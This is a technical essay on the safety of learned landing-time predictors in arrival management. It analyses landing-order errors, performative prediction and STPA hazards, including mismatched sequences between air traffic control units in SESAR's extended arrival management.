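A learned arrival manager usually has a predictor fitted to data, unlike the software the MIT team studied. Because the arrival manager sorts aircraft by predicted landing time, a predictor with a small average error can still put two aircraft in the wrong order.

*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) tests its model on arrivals at Incheon International Airport in South Korea and scores it on both landing time and order.

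### How the Incheon model works

The model jointly predicts landing times for all arrivals within 70 nautical miles of the airport. For each aircraft, it receives the wake category and the latitude, longitude and altitude at six-second intervals over the last two minutes. It receives no data on weather, flight plans, clearances or the runway in use, so any information about these has to come from the aircraft's movements.

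The model is a transformer, a neural network that calculates weights, called attention scores, for how much each piece of input affects the processing of another. Each of the model's three main layers uses attention twice, first within each aircraft's track and then between aircraft, so a flight's predicted time can depend on the traffic around it. For each aircraft, the model outputs a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the remaining flight time, and a standard deviation σ.

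Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, where y is the actual remaining time:

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large σ reduces the penalty for an error in the second term but increases the first term. The average penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the actual errors.

Kim and colleagues used position broadcasts from all of 2023, training the model on the first 80% of the data, tuning it on the next 10% and testing it on the last 10%. If traffic was spread evenly over the year, the test covers only about the last five weeks, which include no summer storms. The number of test examples also overstates the evidence, because a new example starts every six seconds and a flight that spends 20 minutes in the area appears in about 180 overlapping ones.

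The baselines were a linear regression and two methods that combine many decision trees (LightGBM and XGBoost). All three treat each aircraft separately. The order score, Kendall's τ, is the number of aircraft pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in the wrong order is therefore (1 − τ)/2, shown in the last column.

| Model | Mean absolute error (s) | Root mean squared error (s) | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
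|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 113.1 | 150.8 | 0.875 | 6.3% |
| LightGBM | 57.1 | 87.6 | 0.975 | 1.3% |
| XGBoost | 55.8 | 82.0 | 0.978 | 1.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | 38.1 | 58.5 | 0.982 | 0.9% |

The new model's time error is 32% lower than XGBoost's, but it improves the predicted landing order much less. The 0.9% error rate for the order of pairs is also less impressive than it looks, because most pairs are easy to order. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, of which only nine are neighbours in the landing order. At 0.9%, an average of 0.4 of the 45 pairs are wrong, and if those are all neighbours, about 4.5% of neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order.

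One example shows how the extra information about other traffic can help. KAL856 had a shorter route to the runway than ACA063, so all three baselines predicted that it would land first. But there was enough room behind AAR542, the aircraft ahead of ACA063, for controllers to give ACA063 a shortcut, and ACA063 landed first. The new model predicted this order correctly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to vectoring and sequencing patterns it learned from similar traffic. The model got the order right by predicting what the controller would do, and this becomes a problem once the controller can see the prediction.

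### Two different choices at Singapore

*Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a transformer, but handles each aircraft separately. The model covers flights between 10 and 300 miles from Singapore's Changi Airport and updates every second. Its inputs include ground speed, runway direction and the airport's weather reports, which the Incheon model lacks. The data cover about 8,300 flights from October 2022. The mean absolute error was 105 seconds, against 112 for XGBoost. This error is not directly comparable with the Incheon model's, because many of the Changi flights were much further from the airport.

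In *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025), the learned component predicts only when each aircraft will reach the terminal boundary, 50 miles from Changi, and not when it will land. A conventional optimiser then chooses routes, speeds and holding times down to the runway. The work was divided this way because flight times vary more inside the boundary. They had a spread of 81 seconds from 200 miles out to the boundary, and 204 seconds from the boundary to the runway, which is a third of the distance. Controllers do most of their vectoring and holding there.

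The reasoning is sound, but the results don't yet show a benefit in accuracy. In a one-day test, the boundary prediction had an average error of 170 seconds, which is worse than the error Huang and colleagues report for landing itself, though the two can only be compared loosely because the tests used different data. The clearer advantage is that the optimiser has to plan for the uncertain part of the flight. It can also fail by producing no schedule, which is a nuisance but easier for a controller to notice than a wrong schedule. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of several levels of random disturbance, and more runs ended without a feasible schedule as the disturbance grew.

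### From time error to order error

Suppose the arrival manager predicts that aircraft A will land d seconds before aircraft B. Each prediction has an error e, the actual landing time minus the predicted one. The actual interval from A to B is then

d + e_B − e_A

and B lands first if this is negative. Assume that the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation s. The variance of their difference is 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2, and

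P(B lands first) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the variance becomes 2s²(1 − ρ) and the formula changes accordingly. For two aircraft that the tool expects to land a minute apart:

| Standard deviation s | Correlation ρ | Chance that the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0 | 24% |
| 30 s | 0 | 8% |
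| 60 s | 0.8 | 6% |
| 60 s | −0.5 | 28% |

These are realistic values of s. The Incheon model's root mean squared error is close to 60 seconds, and Tielrooij gives 30 seconds for a good onboard prediction 20 minutes out. The normal distribution is used here for convenience, but it is a common assumption. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), for example, makes the same assumption about when aircraft reach waypoints.

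The correlation between two aircraft's prediction errors matters as much as accuracy for getting their landing order right. A stronger headwind on final approach delays both aircraft, so their errors have the same sign and largely cancel out in the predicted gap between them. At a correlation of 0.8, the predicted order is slightly less likely to be wrong than it would be with independent errors half the size. Vectoring can have the opposite effect if a controller sends A on a longer route to let B go ahead, because A then lands later than predicted and B may land earlier.

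The Incheon model predicts a separate standard deviation for each aircraft but omits the correlation between aircraft, because modelling all of them jointly would take much more computation. An arrival manager with only those numbers would calculate a 24% risk for the pair in the table, when the correct figure could be 6% or 28%, depending on the correlation. A predictor meant for sequencing should therefore also output the uncertainty of the interval between neighbours. This adds only one number per neighbouring pair, so the extra computation should be manageable.

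The formula also seems to predict too many reversals, since the order score implied that at most 4.5% of neighbours were reversed in a group of ten. Real neighbours are often more than a minute apart, aircraft close to the runway have smaller errors, and some errors probably cancel. Kim and colleagues do not separate these effects, so their scores do not show how well the model would perform in a tight stream, where the order matters most.

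### What an average hides

Two predictors could both have a mean absolute error of 38 seconds. One might predict every landing 38 seconds too early and so always get the order right. The other might be off by 20 seconds for 97 of every 100 flights and by 620 seconds for the other three. Those three would land about ten minutes from their times on the time line, and they could all be in the same storm.

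The two differ in root mean squared error, at 38 and 109 seconds, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The Incheon model has a root mean squared error of 58.5 seconds and a mean absolute error of 38.1 seconds. If all its errors came from one normal distribution, the root mean squared error would be about 48 seconds, so some predictions are much worse than the typical one. Huang and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 104 seconds and a mean absolute error of 104.6 seconds. The root mean squared error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error, and they are equal only if every prediction is wrong by the same amount, so the calculation probably contains a mistake.

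Their other measure is more useful for safety. It counts the predictions that are wrong by more than a chosen fraction of the remaining flight time. For aircraft from the west, 10 to 50 miles out, 5.5% of predictions were wrong by more than 30%. With ten minutes left to fly, that is an error of more than three minutes, or more than two landing slots. The figure was 1.7% for aircraft from the south.

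Differences in prediction error between arrival directions matter because the streams have to merge. Suppose a model predicts western arrivals 40 seconds too early on average and southern arrivals correctly. A western flight that the tool shows 60 seconds ahead of a southern one is then, on average, only 20 seconds ahead. If each prediction also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the bias raises the chance that the southern flight would land first from 8% to 32%. The same bias might add very little to the average error across all directions.

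A predictor that is better on average can still be worse for many flights. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*, describe PETA, a EUROCONTROL predictor that works best two to six hours before departure. They found that it beat the existing system in about two-thirds of predictions, by an average of 14 minutes, and was worse in the rest, by an average of 7. The overall gain of about 7 minutes per prediction is useful for planning gates and crews. For a safety analysis, someone also has to find out what the predictions that got worse have in common.

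### Five ways to a wrong order

In STPA terms, the predictor supplies the arrival manager's process model. The scheduling software has no other estimate of when an aircraft will land, so it can apply the wake rules correctly to an order that the traffic will not follow. The same error enters the controller's process model through the time line. Radar is the independent check, but it shows where aircraft are now, which may not yet reveal an error in the landing order predicted for 15 minutes ahead.

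Unusual wind can produce such an order without any fault in the software. Take a super arriving from the west and a medium from the east, each with about 40 miles to fly at 250 knots, with the medium due 60 seconds earlier. A westerly wind 20 knots stronger than the model allowed for speeds up the super and slows the medium, changing the interval between them by 93 seconds, so the super arrives 33 seconds before the medium. If the approach controller had planned for the super to follow 3 miles behind the medium, the medium is now close behind the super, where it needs 7 miles, which leads to H-1, the loss of separation.

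The Incheon model can infer the present wind only from the last two minutes of movement, and it has no information about the wind further down the approach. The Singapore models use airport weather reports, which can be half an hour old in the system Zhang and colleagues describe.

A model without weather data can still respond to weather through the controllers' actions. In one example from Incheon, cloud covered most of the sky at 700 and 2,500 feet, and KAL672 began to leave its arrival route. Kim and colleagues think the controller was vectoring it out of the cloud to leave more room behind the aircraft ahead. The model then predicted much later and less certain landing times for the flights behind, especially those furthest out. On a clear day with orderly traffic, its prediction for a flight in a similar position had very little uncertainty. This is encouraging, but the predictions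 changed only after a controller had started to deal with the problem.

A runway change invalidates many predictions at once. In the Changi data, flights arriving from the west had two clusters of arrival times for one landing direction and one for the other, and runway direction was among the most important inputs. The Incheon model has no runway-direction input, so it can keep predicting times for the old runway until the aircraft turn. The Changi model's predictions depend on when someone enters the change. Huang and colleagues identified each flight's runway from where it landed. If the runway input was derived the same way, the model had information in testing that a live tool would not have until the change was announced.

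Rare aircraft are a problem because the model still predicts a landing time for them. The Changi data contain no light aircraft, and the software codes medium, heavy and super aircraft as 1, 2 and 3, so a light aircraft would fall outside that range. If the model treated it as an airliner, it would assume that the last 10 miles take 225 seconds at 160 knots, when they take 360 seconds at the light aircraft's 100 knots. The light aircraft would land more than two minutes later than predicted, and the next airliner would be catching up with it.

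Stale data can reverse the predicted landing order even when the delay is within the data feed's limits. The Incheon model adds the predicted remaining flight time to the current time. If one aircraft's position is a minute old, its predicted landing time is about a minute late, which is enough to cancel a 60-second lead. If every position is equally old, the order does not change. Tests on recorded data may not reveal this problem, because Kim and colleagues smoothed irregular recordings by fitting a curve through the points on both sides of each gap, and a live tool does not yet have the points after the gap.

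Retraining can improve a model's predictions but make the combined system of software and controllers worse. For example, controllers may have learned to allow for the model that predicts western arrivals 40 seconds too early. If a new version removes the bias, controllers who have not heard about the change will still treat those flights as later than the time line shows, and may fit another aircraft in front of one with too little room.

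### Learning from landings that controllers shaped

A recorded landing time depends partly on air traffic control. Pang and colleagues found holding patterns in most of the delayed arrivals they examined. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Based Transfer Learning for Data-Driven Air Traffic Applications*, describe their model as learning controllers' decisions. A predictor trained on recorded landing times estimates when an aircraft will land if controllers do what they usually do.

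This causes trouble in the scheduling formula, where the delay to absorb is the scheduled time minus the predicted time. Suppose an aircraft could land at 12:00 without any delay, but controllers in this sort of traffic usually vector it for two minutes, so the learned predictor gives 12:02. If the scheduled time is 12:03, the display shows one minute to lose. A controller could follow this advisory by adding the minute to the usual vectoring, which delivers the aircraft on time. But a controller could also take the minute as the total delay and skip the usual vectoring, which delivers the aircraft at 12:01, two minutes before its slot and possibly too close to the aircraft ahead.

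One solution is to predict the undelayed time separately. Sharma and Robinson (2015) developed a method for measuring how accurately flights cross the arrival metering point when controllers do not delay them. Engineers could use similar measurements to check a predictor against flights that controllers left alone. Most of these flights will be in light traffic, however, so the check would be less informative about busy periods. Predicting only as far as the terminal boundary also removes terminal controllers' vectoring from the target, but not en-route controllers' actions.

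The problem grows once controllers see the predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. At Incheon, a time line showing ACA063 ahead of KAL856 would give the controller a reason to offer ACA063 the shortcut, and the landing would then confirm the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes such self-fulfilling feedback from self-negating feedback. In a self-negating case, the time line might show two aircraft landing together, and the controller would slow one of them. The prediction would then be recorded as an error, even though it had alerted the controller to the conflict.

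A simple calculation shows how the self-fulfilling kind can hide mistakes. Let n be the time at which controllers would have landed an aircraft without the tool, and p the time the tool shows. Suppose controllers move the landing a fraction k of the way towards p:

actual time = n + k(p − n)

The recorded error is p minus the actual landing time, which equals (1 − k)(p − n). With k = 0.9, a prediction 60 seconds away from n has a recorded error of only 6 seconds. Retraining on the new landing times makes the next prediction equal to the last actual time, so the difference from n shrinks from 60 seconds to 54. After six rounds it is still 32 seconds. If controllers defer completely, k is 1, the recorded error is zero and retraining never changes the prediction.

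Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where predictions match the outcomes they bring about. Stability is a weak guarantee for the arrival manager, because if controllers defer to it completely, any order they can carry out is stable, including one that gives them far too much work. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that success in this framework amounts to making the population highly predictable, and that repeated retraining can have complex and unwieldy effects outside the idealised cases. Here the population would be air traffic controllers, who sometimes have to do something unexpected.

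Real controllers will defer by different fractions. In *The Effect of Advice Information for Arriving Aircraft Landing Order*, people with air traffic control training worked less efficiently when the advice did not match what they intended to do. Retraining data will therefore mix landings that followed the advice with landings that went against it, and engineers can separate them only if the tool records what it displayed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a way to detect changes in data caused by a model's own predictions. Comparing periods with the display on and off would be a more direct test.

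### Constraints that someone could test

Each scenario leads to a constraint that testers could check before the tool goes live. The thresholds here are examples, and each airport would need to set its own.

| Scenario | Safety constraint | Evidence that the tool meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wind | When the tool marks the order of two neighbours as settled, it must be right at least 95% of the time in every wind band | Replays of whole days that the training data did not include, with separate scores for each wind band |
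| Runway change | The tool must not freeze an order that uses times for the old runway | Replays of past runway changes, using only the information available at each moment |
| Rare aircraft | The tool must flag any aircraft whose type is missing or scarce in the training data | Tests of a model trained without one wake category |
| Stale data | The tool must flag any position more than 10 seconds old and must not use it to change the order | Tests that delay the data for one aircraft at a time |
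| Retraining | A new version must not get the order wrong more often in any direction, runway or wake category, and controllers must know what changed | Both versions running on the same live traffic, with the new one hidden from controllers |
| Controllers' actions in the data | Every predicted time must state whether it includes expected delay, and the tool must record what it displayed | Separate scores for undelayed flights, and comparisons with the display on and off |

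The 95% threshold for order is demanding. For two aircraft a minute apart, the formula requires independent errors with a standard deviation below 26 seconds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a standard deviation of 58 seconds is enough. Rare but dangerous pairs need separate tests. To show with 95% confidence that the tool reverses fewer than one in a hundred pairs of a super and a medium, testers would need about 300 such pairs with no reversals. Collecting that many pairs would take a long time at many airports.

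Constraints of this kind also depend on calibrated uncertainty, meaning that a 90% range contains the actual landing time about 90% of the time. The Incheon model's training penalty encourages this, but Kim and colleagues do not report how often landings fell within the predicted ranges. Testers should check coverage separately for each direction, distance and wake category, and count flights rather than six-second examples. The measured coverage of a 90% range is accurate to about 3 percentage points either way with 400 flights, but only to about 13 points with 20 flights.

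Conformal prediction is a popular way to set such ranges from past errors. Its guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) reports that its data fail this condition, because samples from one flight depend on each other and the operating conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. It kept a random tenth of the samples from each run, which weakens the dependence but does not remove it. Arrival data have the same problem, so a range calibrated in one season may be too narrow in the next.

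A single bell curve can also have the wrong shape. If a flight will land in 8 minutes with a shortcut and in 12 without one, it probably won't land at the average of 10. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *FlowATC* (2026) describes a model that samples several possible future paths. Without any charts, it reproduced approach turns and holding patterns in the San Francisco Bay Area. An arrival manager could count how often each landing order occurs in such samples, provided the model samples neighbouring aircraft together.

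Tielrooij added prediction uncertainty to the controllers' time line and found no advantage in three experiments, the third of which tested a version for several runways. Participants had difficulty with the concept, perhaps because they had to imagine several ways the traffic might develop and how likely each was. With real prediction errors from 2014, the display would have offered little useful information more than 30 minutes before landing.

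Tielrooij also proposed a simpler use for the same information, the stable sequence horizon, which is the time before landing within which flights are unlikely to change places. The software could calculate it continuously and freeze the order later on days with uncertain traffic. Controllers would then see whether the order was settled without having to interpret a probability curve.

A predictor needs a way to detect unfamiliar conditions, because its prediction ranges may not reveal them. *PI3NN* (2021) tested several methods on American flight delays, using data from larger airports to represent unfamiliar conditions. The ordinary prediction ranges did not reveal the difference, and only the version with a dedicated detection feature assigned lower confidence to the unfamiliar flights.

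Testers can make conditions unfamiliar to a predictor by leaving them out of its training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) did this with certain manoeuvres for a road-vehicle predictor, then checked whether a detector recognised them as new. For arrivals, testers could leave out strong easterly winds or one runway direction. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures the delay before an alarm and the rate of false alarms, which both suit the task. But its method looks for changes in prediction errors, and the final error in a predicted landing time is known only when the aircraft lands. By then, 15 minutes of other arrivals may already be in the wrong order. Checking predicted times at points along the route would give an earlier warning.

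*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tested a detector on a simulated aircraft that used a neural network to taxi by camera and consistently failed once the evening became dark enough. The detector raised an alert after an average of 13 to 17 time steps, depending on its settings, and gave no false alarms when conditions stayed the same. But according to the paper, no method can guarantee how quickly it will detect a change that nobody has specified in advance. A constraint can therefore set a maximum detection delay for listed conditions such as wind and runway, but not for every unexpected change.

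The tool also needs a limit on how often it changes the order. Huang and colleagues found that XGBoost's predictions jumped from second to second, while their transformer's were smooth. In their example, two aircraft's predicted landing times of 10:05 and 10:08 change a second later to 10:06 and 10:04, which swaps their order. A designer could require the predicted times to favor the new order by a set margin for, say, 30 seconds before the display changes, and testers could count the swaps per flight in a replay. This rule must not apply to a runway change or an emergency, where a slow update is the greater danger.

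Pop-up flights, which take off from nearby airports and enter the arrival plan late, can change the landing order however accurately the tool predicts landing times for flights already in the air. Vanwelsenaere, Ellerbroek and colleagues simulated them in an arrival manager with an extended horizon and found that these flights made the sequence less stable and increased the task load of crews and controllers. Limiting swaps would keep the display steady but leave the new arrival without a realistic place in the order, so the tool should show that the flight is waiting for one.

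## One landing order shared between control units

Every controller who works on a landing order needs the same copy of it. At a busy airport, some of those controllers sit in another building or another country, and their copies can differ. Even with better landing-time predictions, two control units may then each follow their own copy correctly and still send two aircraft to the same merging point at the same minute.

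The problem arises in extended arrival management, a European scheme in which en-route controllers slow aircraft early for a distant airport so that they spend less time circling near it. SESAR, Europe's research programme for air traffic management, developed the scheme with conventional software. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) gives a planning horizon of 200 nautical miles from the airport, with an optional long-range version of 400 to 550 nautical miles.

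### How the order reaches a distant unit

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Step 1 Final SPR* (2015) sets safety and performance requirements for terminal areas that serve several airports, building on the single-airport design. In that design, a flight joins the sequence as it nears the planning horizon. After the flight passes a second horizon, the tool sends an advisory to the controller handling it. Advisories to lose time outnumber those to gain it by about nine to one.

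Europe's ATM Master Plan, the official roadmap for modernising air traffic management, describes two ways to send the message. Where a shared network service exists, the destination unit can use it to reach every relevant sector. Elsewhere, the destination unit sends the message to its neighbour, which forwards it upstream. The receiving sector has to display the information, but the format is chosen locally and can be minutes to lose or gain, a speed, or a time of arrival.

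An upstream controller can delay an aircraft by reducing its speed, giving it fewer shortcuts or starting its descent earlier, but the 2015 requirements exclude detours and holding patterns this far out. The requirements include an estimate that the longer horizon lets controllers absorb an extra two to three minutes of delay without holding.

The sequence manager at the destination may change the order, and the software must keep that change until the sequence manager tells it to recalculate. Upstream controllers who want a different order must arrange it with the sequence manager. They are supposed to apply the advisories and keep checking that aircraft comply, but they can decline an advisory. In an emergency, separation takes full precedence over the sequence.

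An upstream controller's refusal of an advisory may not reach the arrival manager. Depending on the local installation, the controller's link to the arrival manager may be receive-only, in which case the controller has to report the refusal by telephone or another coordination link. If they don't, the arrival manager receives only new position data and its predicted time for the flight does not change, just as if the controller had not yet acted on the advisory.

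The arrival manager must mark any flight that it has deliberately left without a constraint, so controllers need not guess what a blank means. This requirement removes an ambiguity that came up with the 2013 speed advisories.

### What the Heathrow trial measured

In the best-known live trial, controllers at Reims in France slowed flights bound for London Heathrow, using arrival data from the British air traffic provider NATS. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Extended Arrival Management (AMAN) horizon* (2014) reports that flights spent up to a minute less in the holding stacks, and that each minute saved up to 60 kilograms of fuel. It also gives an average fuel saving of 8% per flight. Sixty kilograms is 8% of only 750 kilograms, much less than an airliner would normally burn on such a flight, so the percentage may refer to the last part of the flight.

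Controllers found the extra workload manageable, and the scheme went into regular use. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists Heathrow, Zurich, Germany and the Czech Republic among the places that have adopted it. The Reims exercise is limited as evidence about safety, though, because it involved one upstream centre working for one airport and so could not show what happens when two upstream centres hold different landing orders.

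According to the project, extending the horizon has drawbacks. It involves more sectors, gives the sequence manager a longer sequence and more coordination to handle, and makes the sequence less stable, partly because flights keep taking off inside the horizon. The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks for a single arrival manager, but that the benefits could shrink where the horizons of several arrival managers overlap.

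### Several airports and one en-route sector

Overlap is common in Europe because large airports are close together, so an en-route sector may receive advisories from several arrival managers, each with its own plan. The ATM Master Plan acknowledges that this could cause problems with workload, complexity and performance. SESAR studied the problem through expert prototyping sessions, a fast computer simulation and a real-time simulation in which several terminal areas fed one en-route centre. By 2016 the work had produced the first elements of a solution, but not a general solution.

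SESAR developed an extra tool, the Center Manager, for neighbouring airports whose arrivals cross in the same sector. It takes the plans of the individual arrival managers, predicts where their streams will bunch, and calculates a spacing for the area where the routes intersect. The upstream controller sees either the arrival manager's delay or the Center Manager's, whichever is larger.

Suppose the arrival manager calculates a one-minute delay for a flight and the Center Manager calculates three minutes. The controller sees the three-minute delay, and the flight reaches the runway two minutes after its slot unless the arrival manager reschedules it. The requirements therefore specify that the Center Manager sends its result back to the arrival manager. But the arrival manager's new schedule is also an input to the Center Manager, and the two systems have different times for the same flight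 until both finish recalculating.

Taking the larger delay also doesn't resolve a conflict between two flights. Suppose P and R follow the same route at the same level and 420 knots, with R two minutes behind. The request from P's airport is for a three-minute delay, and the request from R's airport is for none. Each request suits its own airport, but if the flights share the route until P has lost its three minutes, R would have to overtake P. The Center Manager could resolve the conflict inside the area it plans for, but controllers in a sector further out have to refuse one request or separate the flights by level. The ATM Master Plan mentions local agreements on sharing the delay, which would help with the total delay but not with the order of the flights.

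### Two versions of one order

In this example, one airport has two upstream units. Aircraft A and B approach the same merging point at the same level, on routes that meet at 60 degrees. At 12:00 each has 210 nautical miles to fly at 420 knots, so both would arrive at 12:30. Version 1 of the order puts A at 12:30 and B at 12:32, so B's controller slows it to 394 knots. At 12:05 the arrival manager issues version 2, which puts B at 12:30 and A at 12:32, perhaps because that order suits the wake gaps better.

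If both units switch to version 2, A slows to 389 knots, B speeds up to 425, and they cross the merging point two minutes apart. There are four possibilities in all:

| A's unit holds | B's unit holds | A aims for | B aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Version 1 | 12:30 | 12:32 | Two minutes apart |
| Version 1 | Version 2 | 12:30 | 12:30 | Conflict, with the 12:32 slot empty |
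| Version 2 | Version 1 | 12:32 | 12:32 | Conflict, with the 12:30 slot empty |
| Version 2 | Version 2 | 12:32 | 12:30 | Two minutes apart |

In the second line, version 2 has reached only B's unit. On routes that meet at 60 degrees, two aircraft equally far from the merging point are also that far from each other. At 12:25, A and B are 35 miles apart, and neither unit's radar picture looks alarming. By 12:28 they are 14 miles apart, and about 43 seconds before they reach the merging point, their separation falls below the en-route minimum of 5 miles.

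Both displays show an aircraft with no delay left to absorb. Both controllers would pass a check of compliance with their advisories, so the requirement to monitor compliance offers no protection. The sequence manager has the best chance of noticing the problem, because the time line shows 12:32 as A's scheduled time while the software still predicts 12:30. That difference could also mean that A's unit has not acted yet.

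One of the two mismatches is easier to repair than the other. Suppose one controller takes over both aircraft at 12:20. If both are aiming for 12:30, the slot behind them is empty, and the controller can delay one aircraft by two minutes without affecting other traffic. That aircraft has about 70 miles left and would have to slow to 350 knots to absorb the delay through speed alone, so the controller will probably have to vector it as well. If both are aiming for 12:32, the empty slot is in front of them. Reaching it would take about 470 knots, a fifth faster than either aircraft is flying. The controller will more likely move one back to 12:34, which delays every aircraft behind it until there is a gap in the stream.

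One mismatched pair will rarely end in a loss of separation, because a controller who has both aircraft on radar will see them converge. A runway change is more dangerous because it invalidates the entire sequence. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the tool builds a new sequence progressively while controllers handle the affected aircraft by hand. SESAR's validation exercises confirmed an appreciable spike in workload during a runway change. Several mismatched pairs could reach the same controller during that spike.

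### Unsafe control actions between units

The four STPA questions apply to each step of the exchange between units. H-1 is loss of separation, and H-3 is more traffic than a sector's controllers can safely handle.

| Action | Not given | Given | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Send** a sequence (arrival manager) | One of two units never gets the new order (H-1) | The order requires one aircraft to overtake another at the same level (H-1) | The order arrives when speed changes can no longer achieve it, and the next sector has to do the work (H-3) | Updates stop halfway through a runway change, so part of the stream follows the old order (H-3) |
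| **Accept** a sequence (upstream controller) | A controller declines the new order without telling the unit that follows it (H-1) | A controller accepts a delay that puts the aircraft in the path of the one behind (H-1) | A controller accepts an order that a newer one has already replaced (H-1) | A controller keeps working to an accepted time after the order has changed (H-1) |
| **Change** a sequence (sequence manager or arrival manager) | The old landing rate stays in force after a runway closes (H-3) | The change swaps two aircraft when only one unit can still act on it (H-1) | The change comes while one unit is handing an aircraft to another (H-1) | Changes keep coming until controllers spend their time on replanning (H-3) |
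| **Cancel** a flight's place or a whole sequence (sequence manager) | An aircraft with an emergency keeps its old slot, and others fly to times that clash with its real path (H-1) | The sequence manager cancels a plan while upstream units have nothing to replace it, and traffic bunches (H-3) | One unit drops the plan before the other (H-1) | A flight stays out of the sequence after it has rejoined the stream (H-3) |

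The 2015 requirements partly cover the last row. In an emergency, the sequence manager must be able to remove a flight from the sequence, keep its data in case it returns, and reserve runway time for it. The upstream units still need to learn of these changes.

### How the copies come to differ

**Delayed updates** are the simplest cause. If A's unit is two steps from the destination and B's is next to it, version 2 has to pass through an extra system to reach A's unit. A shared network service removes that relay, but it only displays the order on a screen. B's controller might read version 2 at once while A's controller is busy with a storm and hasn't read it yet.

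**Different freeze horizons** produce the same result even when delivery is instant. According to the requirements, cross-border problems can make horizons uneven. If A's unit treats the order as fixed from 12:00 and B's from 12:10, a version 2 issued at 12:05 is too late for A's unit but in time for B's.

Two units may also use different predictors. An advisory to lose two minutes is correct only relative to the prediction used to calculate it. Suppose the arrival manager expects A at 12:30, wants it at 12:32, and sends an advisory to lose two minutes. If the predictor in A's own unit already expects 12:31, a controller who adds two minutes to that time will aim for 12:33. Sending the target time itself avoids this error, but a unit can reintroduce it through its choice of display format.

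**A manual swap** can cause a conflict because the people who arrange it may think they have coordinated it. A's controller phones the sequence manager, they agree to let A go second, and the sequence manager moves the labels, but nobody calls B's controller. If the link carries only the software's own updates, B's unit will not learn of the swap, and both controllers will aim their aircraft for 12:32.

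During **a handover**, the arrival manager can send a new time to the wrong unit. Suppose A's unit passes the aircraft to the next sector at 12:05, quoting 12:30 as its time, while the arrival manager sends version 2 to A's unit. The next sector then has the aircraft but only the old time. The last case is **two airports with incompatible requests**, like those of P and R. Each airport's plan is consistent in itself, but the two plans conflict.

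SESAR's safety assessment covers part of this. It lists an outdated sequence as a hazard, with conflicts in the unit's own sector and downstream as the expected effect. It traces the hazard's causes with an adapted fault tree, and the seven it gives are mostly failures: an arrival manager or Center Manager out of service, a wrong clock, a wrong input by the sequence manager, a controller who fails a coordination task, broken coordination equipment, and incorrect flight data. The uneven freeze horizons fit none of these. The phoned swap could count as a failed coordination task, but a designer could not tell from that label what to change.

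The assessment rates all those causes as minor, which is reasonable for one pair in light traffic. It allows an outdated sequence at most twice per thousand hours of operation, a limit based on expert judgement. Suppose a tool swaps one pair an hour across two units, and one swap in a hundred leaves the units with different orders. This mismatch would occur ten times per thousand hours, five times the limit, even if no component failed.

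### Why frequent reordering makes this likelier

Each new version of the landing order can cause the units' copies to differ. Suppose two units typically act on an update a minute apart. They disagree for 5% of a 20-minute period if the order of aircraft A and B changes once, and for 30% if it changes six times.

A learned predictor can increase the number of versions of the landing order in several ways. Its output can jump from second to second, as it did in the Changi tests. In a joint model like the one from Incheon, a controller who vectors one aircraft can change the predicted times, and so the order, of aircraft in another unit. If two units run the same learned predictor but only one installs the retrained version, their landing orders will start to differ even if the traffic hasn't changed.

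When new versions arrive too often, people also can't check them in time. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) repeats an example from a 2021 paper by Johnson, Kopeikin and Leveson, in which software proposes plans for a fleet of unmanned aircraft and a human operator approves them. The software updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing, and by the time the operator approves a plan, it no longer fits the mission. An upstream controller who needs 40 seconds to check a landing order would have the same problem if a new one arrived every 30 seconds.

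A failure limit for such a tool is also hard to write. The SESAR Joint Undertaking allows the Center Manager to assess the need for delay incorrectly about once in seven months, but concedes that nobody can demonstrate failure rates for software in the usual way. A conventional calculation at least has a right answer to compare with, whereas a learned predictor is slightly wrong about almost every flight, so someone would first have to decide how large an error counts as incorrect.

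### What the extensions of STPA add

An analyst can describe the two-version conflict in ordinary STPA by writing that A's controller must not aim for 12:30 when B's controller is also aiming for it, much as the MIT team did for two facilities with incompatible clearances. But the analyst examines one controller's action at a time, and the method includes no prompt to consider the other controller. Several researchers, all connected with Leveson's group at MIT, have tried to make that step systematic.

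*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) presents a method for analysing a system that exists only as a written concept. The analyst turns the text into control loops, then checks for gaps or conflicts in responsibility, incomplete loops, and poor coordination between controllers who affect the same process. Poor coordination includes inconsistent commands, commands with no order of priority, and controllers whose models of the same process have diverged.

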